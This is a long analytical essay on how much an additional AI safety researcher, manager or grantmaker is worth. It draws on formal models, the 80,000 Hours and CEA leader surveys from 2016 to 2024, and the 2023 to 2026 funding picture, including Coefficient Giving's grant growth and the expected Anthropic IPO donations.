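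*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) likewise divides the field's total benefit by the number of researchers. In its middle case, 2,500 researchers save 12.5 billion years of life, or 5 million years each. In its cautious case, 10,000 researchers save 8.3 million years, or 830 years each. The number of researchers accounts for only a factor of four in this 6,000-fold difference, and the rest comes from the assumed benefit of the research.

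Two formal models from October 2026 leave out researchers and measure safety effort by the share of computing power that goes to it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), research builds up a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger in every later month, and the productivity of research can change as AI systems become more capable. Early knowledge protects for longer, but later research may have better systems to work with, and a single discount rate hides these two effects. The model's productivity figure implies that about eight months of safety work at the usual share would halve all later danger, but the figure was chosen to match a judgment about risk, not measured.

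*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a similar rule to show how quickly the value of extra effort could fall. Half of the learning doesn't depend on safety's share of computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of that share. Moving all computing power into safety would multiply the share by 20 but learning by only 0.5 + 0.5√20, or about 2.74. The paper says its numbers are not estimates. The rule is also about computing power, not staff, so it applies to an additional researcher only if her work depends heavily on experiments.

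In these models, value per researcher falls as the field grows only where the modeler chose a curve with that property. None of the curves was fitted to the output of AI safety research, so the use of a logarithm in several models adds no evidence that returns are logarithmic. The models are more useful for identifying which disagreements matter. For example, two people who disagree about stipends and workshops may find that they agree about the students and differ only over whether the discount rate is above or below 13%.

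Funders should also discount very large estimated differences between programmes, because the estimates may be wrong. A critic of the microdooms model cited a 2011 argument by Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, against taking expected-value estimates literally even when they are unbiased. Suppose a funder thinks that programmes typically differ in value by a factor of ten, and that a model like the center's is typically wrong by a factor of a hundred. If the programmes' values and the model's errors both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, she should shrink the estimated difference to a fifth of its size on that scale. The NeurIPS social's 170-fold advantage over funding a scientist then falls to less than threefold. She should still pay for the social, but a million dollars would buy more than 190 of them, and only a few conferences a year are worth holding one at.

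## What 80,000 Hours and its surveys of leaders have said since 2015

A model's estimate of the value of one more researcher depends on the curve the modeller chooses. Another approach is to ask leaders of organisations what they are short of and how much money they would give up for a good employee. 80,000 Hours first did this in 2016, and it and others have run similar surveys since. Nearly all of them covered organisations in the effective altruism movement, which also works on global poverty and animal welfare, so AI safety groups supplied only a few of the answers. The wording and the respondents also changed from survey to survey, which probably accounts for some of the largest apparent shifts in opinion.

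### People or money, 2015 and 2016

In its 2015 article on talent gaps, 80,000 Hours argued that its readers put too much weight on earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. It thought most of the causes they supported, including AI safety, already needed people more than money. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had added $1 million, which it estimated would cover the remaining good proposals. Two university centres had raised large grants and might not be able to fill all their posts. 80,000 Hours knew of other rich donors who wanted to pay safety researchers but thought there were too few capable ones. It doubted that higher pay would help much, because the skills took years to learn and few people were interested.

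If the $1 million really covered every good proposal that was left, another donation that year would have added little, while another researcher with a good proposal could probably have found funding quickly. Some donors worried instead that nobody could make progress on the problem. A researcher who proved them wrong would have been worth far more than her results alone, because earlier demonstrations of progress had brought in a lot of new money.

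The article also gave reasons to keep thinking about money. Anyone can help fill a funding gap, but only people with the right skills can fill a talent gap, so advice about donations is useful to more readers. It is also easier to give away 30% of an income than 30% of a working week.

In August 2016, 80,000 Hours asked 16 organisations to place themselves on a scale from 1 (limited mainly by talent) to 5 (limited mainly by funding). 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) reports an average of 2.1, or 1.6 when weighted towards larger organisations. Yet managers at these organisations spent 12% of their time on fundraising and only 9% on hiring. 80,000 Hours suggested that they might have seen no suitable candidates to pursue, or might have been neglecting recruitment. The scale also cannot distinguish an organisation short of both people and money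 from one short of neither.

Twelve of the organisations valued their most recent hire, at a median of $307,000 and a mean of $505,000. The wording of the question left it unclear whether this was a single or an annual payment. 80,000 Hours later divided the answers by four, the typical number of years someone in their late twenties stays in a job, which gave a median between $77,000 and $307,000 a year.

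### Doubling the applicants or the funding

In 80,000 Hours' next and larger survey, *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 38 people, mostly senior staff, answered at least some of the questions. Only four worked at organisations devoted to AI: two at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, and one each at AI Impacts and DeepMind. This time the organisations rated their lack of talent and lack of funding on separate scales from 0 to 4, giving about 2.5 for talent and 1.2 for funding.

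80,000 Hours also asked how much more good each organisation would do over three years if its funding doubled, or if its pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, doubled. Eighteen people answered. Their answers can be turned into elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1%, and it equals the exponent e in a power law.

| | Twice the applicants | Twice the funding |
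|---|---|---|
| Extra good done, weighted by size of organisation | 49% | 28% |
| Elasticity | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Value of the next unit after doubling, relative to before | 75% | 64% |
| Extra good done, unweighted average | 48% | 36% |

Both elasticities are below 1, so leaders expected diminishing returns to applicants and to money. But they expected returns to diminish more slowly than on a logarithmic curve, where each doubling halves the value of the next unit. With an elasticity of 0.58, the growth of AI safety from 400 people to 1,100 would make the next researcher worth about 65% as much as in 2022, compared with 36% on the logarithmic curve.

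If the two effects multiply, doubling applicants and funding together would raise output by 91%. By these answers, returns diminish mostly when one input grows without the other. But the answers concern single organisations. A manager who imagines twice as many applicants for her own posts has no reason to subtract the people other organisations would lose or the work they would duplicate, so the elasticity for the field as a whole is probably lower.

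The answers are weaker evidence that people were scarcer than money, because the gap shrinks from 21 percentage points to 12 without the weighting and individual answers varied widely. Elasticities also compare the effects of equal percentage increases, which may cost very different amounts. Doubling an organisation's funding costs as much as its whole budget, while doubling its applicants might take only a recruiter and some advertising, or might be impossible. A donor would need to know which is the case before choosing between funding the organisation and helping it find applicants.

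Respondents were mostly pessimistic about ending the shortage by spending more money. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% would bring in about 10% more hires and increase total costs by about 30%. Another said that the qualified people "just don't really exist". But a few wanted to raise pay or spend more on recruitment and training.

A separate question at the same event asked how much more good a well-informed donor would do with a $1 billion lottery win than with $100 million. The median of 20 answers was 4.5 times as much, which is surprisingly low. If returns were logarithmic and the movement already had about $10 billion to spend, both prizes would be small additions to the total, and the larger should do more than nine times as much good. The respondents seem to have thought that a single donor would run out of good projects, or of time to judge them, well before spending all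 the money.

### The price of a hire in 2018

80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) repeated most of the questions with 37 people, about two-thirds of those approached. Five came from organisations mainly concerned with AI. The average ratings were 2.8 for lack of talent and 1.5 for lack of funding. The article restates the 2017 averages as 2.6 and 1.1, probably because it no longer gave larger organisations more weight. By these figures, both shortages grew slightly and the difference between them narrowed from 1.5 to 1.3, a change too small to mean much with so few respondents.

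The dollar figures don't clearly show that people became scarcer between 2017 and 2018. The median amount respondents wanted for doing without a recent hire for three years rose from $1 million to $3 million for a senior hire and from $250,000 to $450,000 for a junior one. But the averages fell, from $8.2 million to $7.4 million for senior hires and from $1.3 million to $1.05 million for junior ones, and 80,000 Hours described the two years' answers as very similar. The wording also changed. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked leaders to imagine that the person had not been available for anyone to hire for a further three years, and in 2018 that she had to stop working. Losing someone in the middle of her work is more disruptive than never having hired her, so leaders had reason to name a higher price in 2018 even if the supply of people hadn't changed.

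One question in the 2018 survey was how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. One in ten respondents said $350,000 or less, and one in ten said $8.2 million or more. The median for an AI strategy researcher was $1.4 million.

How much $2.5 million is worth depends on what else Open Philanthropy would do with it. 80,000 Hours suspected that some respondents had in mind similar grants that year, while others had in mind the funder's least valuable spending, perhaps on global health thirty years later. The median answers in the same survey implied that a fund for improving the long-term future was about 33 times as cost-effective as one for global development. Someone who shared that view and was thinking of global development would be valuing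 the researcher at only about $75,000 in donations to the long-term fund. The estimates also include no deduction for replaceability, because the question described somebody who would otherwise not be in the community at all.

To measure urgency, 80,000 Hours then asked leaders how long a delay would make two later hires worth only as much as one recent hire. The median answer, from 24 people, was two years, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year (1.41 times 1.41 is about 2). The Center for AI Safety's 20% rate is calculated differently and means that next year's research is worth 0.8 times this year's. Calculated that way, the leaders' rate is 29%, close to the 30% that the center considered plausible.

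The agreement may well be a coincidence. Some respondents placed little value on the second person because their organisation had no use for two people with the same skills, which raises the implied rate. Three respondents answered just six months. 80,000 Hours listed better reasons for a high rate, such as that early recruits can manage and attract later ones, but it put little weight on the specific figures.

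### Why organisations did not hire faster

80,000 Hours gave a similar warning about the values respondents placed on recent hires. Many respondents had answered quickly, and some might have been influenced by the previous year's results. Respondents had not subtracted what the employee could have achieved elsewhere, or what donors could have done with the money. 80,000 Hours advised readers not to change their views much because of the numbers.

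Readers were also puzzled that organisations that valued a junior employee at several hundred thousand dollars were hiring slowly and turning away applicants who looked well qualified. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (October 2018) estimated that the organisations had made roughly 30 to 50 hires in total over the previous year, and tried to explain why they hadn't made more.

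Its explanation was mostly about how a past hire differs from a future one. By the time an organisation values a recent hire, it has already found and trained her, and it trusts her and knows she is good at the job. The next hire will take up senior people's time and may not work out. Small organisations also limit how fast they grow. One that can take on only three people this year cares a great deal about getting the best three, but it has no room for a fourth, even a good one.

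80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, published in May 2019, uses an example to show how supervision affects the value of a hire. Three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, but each would take up $100,000 worth of a manager's time, so they would add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The first produces only 36% more than the second but adds five times as much. If supervision cost only $50,000, the three would add $100,000, $60,000 and $50,000. More managers, or cheaper ways of managing, can therefore make it worth hiring a candidate who would otherwise add nothing.

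The same article points out that a high price may show only that an organisation has little use for more money. An organisation that can raise funds whenever it likes will refuse a very large donation rather than lose an average employee, so its answers would be very poor evidence of the value of staff. 80,000 Hours still concluded that leaders thought their recent hires added a great deal, plausibly more than a donation of $100,000 or more a year to the same organisation, but it cautioned against relying on the precise figures. It also estimated that the 20 or so organisations had only 20 to 40 openings a year between them.

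Several critics thought the phrase "talent constrained" was a bigger problem than the numbers. One commenter on the October post said it invited a false comparison with "funding constrained", because an organisation short of funding can use more money at once, while these organisations lacked the capacity to use the talented people who were already applying. Another said that organisations would hire almost any number of senior people who met a very high standard, but that there would always be more good junior people than places. He worried that a 23-year-old management consultant would read about the shortage, leave a promising career and end up as an "EA perennial applicant" (EA stands for effective altruism).

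A third commenter disputed 80,000 Hours' claim that the figures were most useful to someone with a job offer. The commenter argued that the organisation must still train a new hire and learn to trust her, so the value of an established employee overstates what she would add. The 80,000 Hours member who wrote the survey question replied that organisations have already borne about half of the hiring costs by the time they make an offer, and that donations used to hire new staff run into the same costs. The commenter was not persuaded, because organisations that deliberately limit their growth would probably spend extra money on something else. The question's writer agreed that his wording had probably been a mistake.

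In *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, agent18 describes using 80,000 Hours since 2017 and spending weeks on its articles to decide on a career, but finding many of its claims hard for an outsider to check.

### The 2018 correction

80,000 Hours published its correction in November 2018, in an article about misconceptions that it accepted were partly its own fault. It said problem areas were rarely short of talent in general. They were short of people with specific skills, and it would be clearer to name those skills. For AI, 80,000 Hours named four groups:

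- machine-learning researchers who understood the alignment problem, especially those able to define a new area of research
- people who could run the operations of a small non-profit or an academic institute
- strategy and policy researchers who could bring order to questions that nobody had yet formulated well
- people with the expertise and standing to take influential government jobs

This correction considerably changed the meaning of the earlier advice. Posts often stay empty because they need an unusual combination of skills, so a shortage of talent may mean that most able people can't easily help, not that any able person should apply. The correction also made the value of "a researcher" harder to discuss, because somebody who could open up a new line of research might be worth many times as much as a competent engineer in the same field, and the engineer might not be scarce.

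It also pointed out that organisations usually describe what they need over the next year or so, while a student building up skills should be asking what the field will need in five to twenty years. The answers can change quickly. In 2017, respondents named operations as a need 23 times, counting both their own organisation and the whole movement. In 2018 they named it 41 times, more than any other skill. In 2019 the total, corrected for sample size, dropped by 16.

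In a 2019 survey of the movement's members, Rethink Priorities found that 29% said a lack of suitable job openings was a significant barrier to getting more involved, and 23% said jobs in the movement were too hard to get. Yet 462 respondents had at least three years' work or graduate experience in the skills that leaders most often said they needed. Either these people lacked something more specific or the organisations couldn't take them on.

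### Managers become the complaint

Most of these surveys took place at an annual event held by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In July 2019, CEA and 80,000 Hours sent a new survey to 56 people, and 33 replied. Only two were from DeepMind or MIRI, though others worked partly on AI. CEA reported that ratings for lack of people and lack of money had changed very little since 2018. The scale had changed from 0–4 to 1–5, so CEA added one point to the earlier scores before comparing them.

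The new scale also defined its scores. An organisation was supposed to give itself a low score for lack of talent if it could hire many outstanding people given the money or the capacity to absorb them. The earlier ratings had not separated a shortage of candidates from a shortage of managers, so the comparison with 2018 is less reliable than the added point suggests.

CEA also published the other constraints respondents named. Management and the ability to absorb new staff came up far more often than any others. One respondent wrote that their organisation could hire more researchers if it could offer better supervision and more guidance on what to study. Another said that learning and teaching new kinds of work held their organisation back much more than a lack of good candidates did. These answers describe a field limited by mentorship, in which one more junior researcher adds little.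 Management had already ranked near the top of the skills lists in 2017 and 2018, so the shortage was probably not new.

The sample was narrow, as readers complained in the comments on *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities* (2019). One of them estimated that about half the respondents worked in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. A CEA employee confirmed that the event leaned towards people concerned with the long-term future. He said that CEA had invited about 100 people to the first forum, in 2016, and had since chosen a smaller group of people who shaped the movement's direction. That group is reasonable to ask about priorities, but it leaves out many people who supervise AI safety research.

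### Funding and people in 2021

In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement, up from about $10 billion in 2015, and that it had 7,400 active members. The money had grown by about 37% a year, faster than the number of people. Part of the 2015 forecast had come true by 2017, when Open Philanthropy's grants had risen from about $30 million a year to between $200 million and $300 million. Todd warned that his figures were extremely rough and mostly off the top of his head.

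He illustrated what the imbalance meant with an example where donors employ 30% of the members at $100,000 each and can spend 2% of their capital a year forever.

| | People | Capital | Annual income | Cost of salaries | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2,500 | $10 billion | $200 million | $75 million | $125 million |
| 2021 | 7,500 | $50 billion | $1,000 million | $225 million | $775 million |

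Much of this depended on FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Its founders accounted for $16.5 billion of Todd's $46 billion. With their money included, his estimates give about $6.2 million of committed money per active member in 2021, against $4 million in his example for 2015. Without it, the 2021 figure is also $4 million, so money would have grown no faster than membership. The surplus in the example would still have grown, to roughly $375 million a year. The example also counts only salaries, and AI safety researchers who need a lot of compute cost more than that.

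Todd thought the surplus made three kinds of people especially valuable: researchers who could think of large new projects, managers and founders who could run them, and grantmakers who could assess them. He would typically rather find one such person than a donor giving $3 million a year, and often than a donor giving $10 million a year. For more junior and supporting staff, he put the equivalent donation at $400,000 to $4 million a year.

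Despite these high values, he counted only about 240 supporting jobs a year in 80,000 Hours' main problem areas, for perhaps 1,000 early-career members who wanted one. He thought a shortage of leaders limited the number of junior jobs, because each new project needs a leader before it can employ anyone else. He also mentioned a lack of mentors. If he was right, another junior researcher would often have been competing for an existing job, while another leader could have created several. His $400,000 figure makes sense for someone who fills a post that would otherwise stay empty, but not for every person looking for one.

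### The 2023 and 2024 forums

CEA's forum became the Meta Coordination Forum in 2022, according to the wiki entry *Leaders Forum*. "Meta" refers to work that supports other work, such as recruitment. For the 2023 forum, CEA staff ran the only survey in the series that was solely about AI safety. Justen, Base and Li sent it to 54 experts at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 19 replied. Eight worked only on governance, eight only on technical questions, and three on both.

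Survey respondents ranked information security experts first among the groups the field should make more effort to recruit, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. In written answers, many asked for seniority and recognised expertise, including senior researchers and policymakers with technical knowledge. So the respondents wanted more technical people, but many of those they had in mind were already well established. Justen and colleagues warn that the results reflect the views of experts known to CEA, and that the 35 who didn't reply may have thought differently.

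Their views on timing don't fit the very high discount rates from the 2018 survey. Four or five respondents thought the next year or two would be an especially good time for work on AI safety. About eight preferred to pace the effort, because they expected opportunities to stay as good for five to ten years. But the two surveys had different respondents and questions, and a manager can urgently need to fill a post even if the field as a whole has no urgent need for more people.

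Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* covered 25 attendees, chosen with particular attention to the movement's branding and funding decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the value of leadership and strategy over the next five years at 6.8 on average. They also rated management, policy expertise and media skills highly, but rated many technical skills lower. AI safety researchers might have answered differently.

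The 2024 survey improved on earlier surveys by asking separately about the best candidate, the runner-up and an empty post. Comparing its answers with the earlier averages shows how much the results depend on the question.

| Survey | What respondents put a price on | Junior, average | Senior, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A recent hire, unavailable to anyone for three more years | $1.3 million | $8.2 million |
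| 2018 | A recent hire, unable to work for anyone for three years | $1.05 million | $7.4 million |
| 2024 | Getting the first-choice candidate instead of the second | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| 2024 | Filling the post instead of leaving it empty | $272,000 | $1.45 million |
| 2024 | A similar person joining the movement | $2.0 million | $7.3 million |

The 2018 and 2024 figures do not show how the value of a senior hire changed, because the survey questions differed. The value of filling a senior post in 2024 was four-fifths lower than the value of a senior hire in 2018, but the earlier questions concerned a trained employee over three years and made no allowance for a replacement. The figures of $7.4 million in 2018 and $7.3 million in 2024 are similar but not comparable either, since the later one covers everything a person might do in a lifetime.

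For a job applicant, the useful comparison is between the $89,000 and the $272,000. On average, the first-choice candidate for a junior post added about a third of the value of filling it, because the runner-up would have provided the rest, and the proportion was almost the same for senior posts. The median ratio between the two values implies a smaller advantage. It was 5 for junior posts and 4 for senior ones, so the best candidate added about a fifth of the value of filling a junior post and a quarter for a senior one. The candidate's contribution to the field also includes whatever the runner-up goes on to do elsewhere.

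Rethink Priorities inferred from the last row of the table that a project that recruits one typical junior employee a year could justify a budget of $2 million. This holds if the recruit finds a post that somebody wants filled. If there are already more good applicants than posts, part of the recruit's value comes at the expense of whoever would otherwise have had the job. Several respondents found the questions too difficult, and answers to each question typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so the ratios between rows are more reliable than the dollar amounts.

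### The advice in 2026

*The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, published by 80,000 Hours in January 2026, relays the views of Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, and reports that other leaders had said much the same. It begins with research managers, who are hard to find because people worried about AI usually want to do research themselves. A good research manager needs to know something about the subject but needn't be a great researcher, and the article suggests project managers and executive coaches as candidates. It also lists executives who have managed and expanded a team of more than 30, founders, field-builders, mid-career professionals and people who enjoy operations work. MATS employs research managers, so Kidd has a direct interest in recruiting more of them, but he also sees what happens to many new researchers.

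80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites an estimate by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that about 2,000 people will train through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 in fellowships for other kinds of work. The research fellows would outnumber the roughly 600 technical researchers on Stephen McAleese's 2025 list by more than three to one, though some fellows study governance and some may already have been in the field. If a quarter of the 2,000 fellows stayed as junior researchers and each mentor could take four, the field would need 125 more mentors.

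The guide also says AI safety has many people early in their careers and few seasoned managers, so experienced staff sometimes have to manage even when they would be more useful doing something else. This shortage lowers the value of entering technical research for people who need close supervision, because supervising them takes time from the supervisor's own work. It raises the value of people who can supervise others or work alone.

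80,000 Hours cites BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety with a staff of seven, as part of its case for field-building. By its account, nearly 1,000 former students now have full-time AI safety jobs. If the courses made each of them 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or about 14 per staff member. The 10% is an assumption, and the estimate does not account for other applicants the students displaced. The figure of nearly 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's count of 1,100 people in the whole field in 2025, unless his count was much too low or BlueDot uses a broader definition of an AI safety job.

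The supply of junior researchers has grown greatly since 2015, when the field had a few dozen people and donors couldn't find enough of them to fund. By 2026, fellowships were training thousands. The need for managers has changed much less. Leaders put management near the top of their lists in 2017, and Todd wrote in 2021 that he had considered managers and grantmakers among the movement's greatest needs since 2015. 80,000 Hours now gives the need for managers more prominence than it did when it wrote about talent in general.

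Applicants are still confused by the message. In the discussion of *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026), one participant argued that if organisations can't hire because more staff would be too hard to coordinate, then adding to their capacity to coordinate would do a lot of good. The participant also expected organisations working on such urgent problems to be more willing to train strong people who weren't yet a perfect fit. Another participant, Nick Laing, saw a mismatch between telling people that the world needs them to work on AI and having too few jobs for the good people who want to. The newer advice about managers addresses the first complaint but does less for recent graduates, who can't yet run a team of 30 and will probably need one of the scarce managers themselves.

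## What funders say and how they spend

In the 2017 and 2018 surveys, leaders rated their shortage of people as worse than their shortage of money. Funders' budgets are a partial check on such answers, because they show whether money is running out or piling up. In 2023, one of the main sources of small AI safety grants was running out of money. By August 2026, the largest funder was committing as much in a month as it had in all of 2025.

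### The shortage after FTX

The FTX Future Fund, a charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety projects before the exchange went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, quoted their warning that the fund would apparently be unable to honour many promised grants. Many projects had to return money received since August.

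The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, soon had far more good applications than money. In 2023 the head of its parent organisation estimated that the fund could spend $1 million a month on projects above its bar (calebp, *EA Funds organisational update*). The fund expected only $360,000 a month, with $120,000 coming from donors and $240,000 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in matching money. Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers, quoted a colleague who wanted to fund a third to a half of the AI safety projects he had looked at, far more than the fund could afford. Many applicants were MATS fellows hoping to continue research they had begun in the programme. If an additional independent researcher had won a grant that year, someone almost as good would probably have gone without one.

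The fund was short of staff too. It made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, and *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports that the fund could no longer reliably answer urgent applications in time. Its parent organisation had one full-time employee. The fund's chair was stepping down, and *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (2023) advertised for a replacement that October.

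An appeal to donors narrowed the gap within weeks. By mid-September the fund had about $3.3 million for the next six months, or $550,000 a month, which left it $450,000 a month short. Open Philanthropy had far more money but had trouble giving it away. Peter Favaloro, who worked on its technical safety grants, said in a forum comment that a shortage of grantmakers had held his team back for a year or two. He added that the team had been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

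### Coefficient Giving's change of pace

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its grantmaking in these areas expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. August alone accounted for $352 million.

Annual spending is rising more slowly than these figures suggest, because many of the grants cover several years. Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Large grants also make up much of the total. Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that plans to do large-scale alignment research. The Resolution and Redwood grants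 together account for almost a quarter of the year's total of about $1 billion.

Coefficient Giving thinks money is worth more to organisations today than it will be in two years, for two reasons. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years, so some work can't wait. A wave of new donations may also be coming, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use the money well.

Diminishing returns are another reason to spend sooner. If the field's annual spending triples in two years and returns are logarithmic, an additional dollar will then do a third as much good as it does now. A funder who expects this should bring some spending forward, even if she thinks dangerous AI is decades away. This argument works only if organisations can use more money now. Coefficient Giving evidently thinks its strongest grantees can, since it encourages them to ask for more compute and to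 pay higher salaries.

It also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. This seems to contradict Favaloro, whose team could find few projects ready to fund, but "project" in the newer statement probably includes ideas that nobody has taken up. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser, the manager who wrote it, says that dozens of organisations ought to exist but don't, and names founders as another bottleneck. So the shortage is at least partly of people who can start and run projects. A junior researcher doesn't relieve that shortage, though she may find a job on a project that someone else starts.

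Coefficient Giving is trying to find such founders through Project Tailwind. According to *Open Thread 451*, the project offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation around it. It is aimed particularly at staff of the leading AI companies. The safety field gains a person if a founder previously worked on making models more capable, but if she already worked on safety at her company, it gains only the difference in value between her old job and her new one, plus whoever replaces her.

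The clearest case of money bringing in new people is an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, which Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman is founding. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. The institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. A hundred would add about a sixth to the 600 technical researchers on Stephen McAleese's 2025 list.

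### Other funders and the expected donations

By rough public estimates for 2026, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, was on course to direct about $350 million to AI safety, the OpenAI Foundation $250 million and Macroscopic Ventures $100 million. Coefficient Giving and several smaller funders bring the total to nearly $1.8 billion, though this counts some money twice. Governments also contribute. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put its Alignment Project at £27 million in February 2026, with grants to 60 projects in eight countries. A narrower call for proposals, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), run with Macroscopic, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

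These sums could soon look small. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the IPO valuation, into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares.

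How much of this money will reach AI safety, and when, is very uncertain. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the charities preparing for the money include groups working on extreme poverty and animal welfare. If the founders gave away 5% of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get $560 million a year, about half of what Coefficient Giving is committing in 2026. If they gave away 10% each year and half of that went to AI safety, the field would get $5.6 billion a year.

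Funding for AI safety also depends on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and would, if anything, have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the field's older donors are heavily exposed too. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple who provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, had little direct exposure at the end of 2025. Forbes India's *Change agents* put their remaining fortune and their foundation's assets at about $21 billion and their Anthropic stake, already in a non-profit, at $500 million. But the stake must have grown with Anthropic's valuation, and a crash in AI shares would probably hurt other technology shares too.

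Another person Chen consulted thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety is worth much less if AI progress stalls. That may be true for the world as a whole, but people whose salaries depended on the boom would still be competing for a smaller pool of money, as the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants were in 2023. There would also be many more of them than there were then.

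### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

Muehlhauser says dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. In March 2026 a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker guessed that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were finding and assessing such grants. If they gave away $1.8 billion a year, each would handle $30 million to $60 million. Muehlhauser expects a new hire to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. His lower figure is believable because it is consistent with that range.

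The hire's value depends on how long the $30 million would otherwise have gone unspent. If it would have waited only a year, her contribution is the value of spending it sooner, which is about $6 million at the Center for AI Safety's discount rate of 20% and $1.5 million at 5%. But if donations arrive faster than funders can hire, the backlog may never clear. A new grantmaker then makes grants that nobody would otherwise have made in time, and her contribution is much closer to the full $30 million. Even $1.5 million is several times what most researchers cost.

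The case for more grantmakers depends on their grants doing good. Most grants pay people, and if those people already work in AI safety, the grant may only move them from one project to another. The case is therefore strongest when grants bring in outsiders or make existing researchers much more productive. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, speaking for herself, said that drawing people into the field was one of her team's top priorities.

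A commenter who has sometimes been a temporary grantmaker for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that the shortage was real. He named five well-known organisations, including MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He said his fund's temporary staff review applications for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to groups like these, and he asked why, if that works, Coefficient Giving can't do the same.

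Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It may want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, and other funders have less to give.
- It may have uses for more money that are worthwhile but fall short of Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It may have found a use for more money only after its last grant, and staff can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting in the queue.

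Only the last two are shortages of grantmakers. The second means the funder has looked at the opportunity and prefers to keep the money for something better, and more staff would not change that. Muehlhauser added that most of the new staff time on his team would go into identifying gaps and recruiting founders, which takes far longer than answering applications.

The reader who had counted 28 people in the field for every grantmaker thought this was a light load. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker is responsible for about three organisations, and renewing a grant to an established group should be quick. The grantmaker who replied agreed that some renewals are quick, but said it was useful to spend longer on others, for example by helping with plans and key hires. The reader still thought the ratio mattered, because if there were one grantmaker per worker, some grantmakers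 clearly ought to do other work. He is right about that case, but 28 workers per grantmaker is far from it, and a grantmaker trying to create ten new organisations may be working on ones that have no staff yet.

A third commenter suspected that the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants. In that case, he argued, grantmakers might do more good by taking jobs in the field, unless they can reliably get new projects started, and he had seen no evidence that they can. Coefficient Giving provides a little evidence. Its technical team roughly tripled its staff in 2025, and its grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. One member thought that the impact per dollar had stayed about the same, but that was an opinion of the team's own grants, formed before most of the results were in.

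The hiring round drew the angriest replies. Muehlhauser had extended the deadline because too few people had applied, but a rejected applicant later posted an email reporting more than 1,500 applications. Both statements can be true if few of the 1,500 were suitable, but people who had spent days applying were understandably annoyed. Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving often hires generalists straight from university, but can take on only so many without more managers. He said managers' time is also one reason it won't lower its standard. A commenter suggested hiring more managers. That may be the best answer, though Coefficient Giving would then face the same shortage of managers that organisations reported in 2019.

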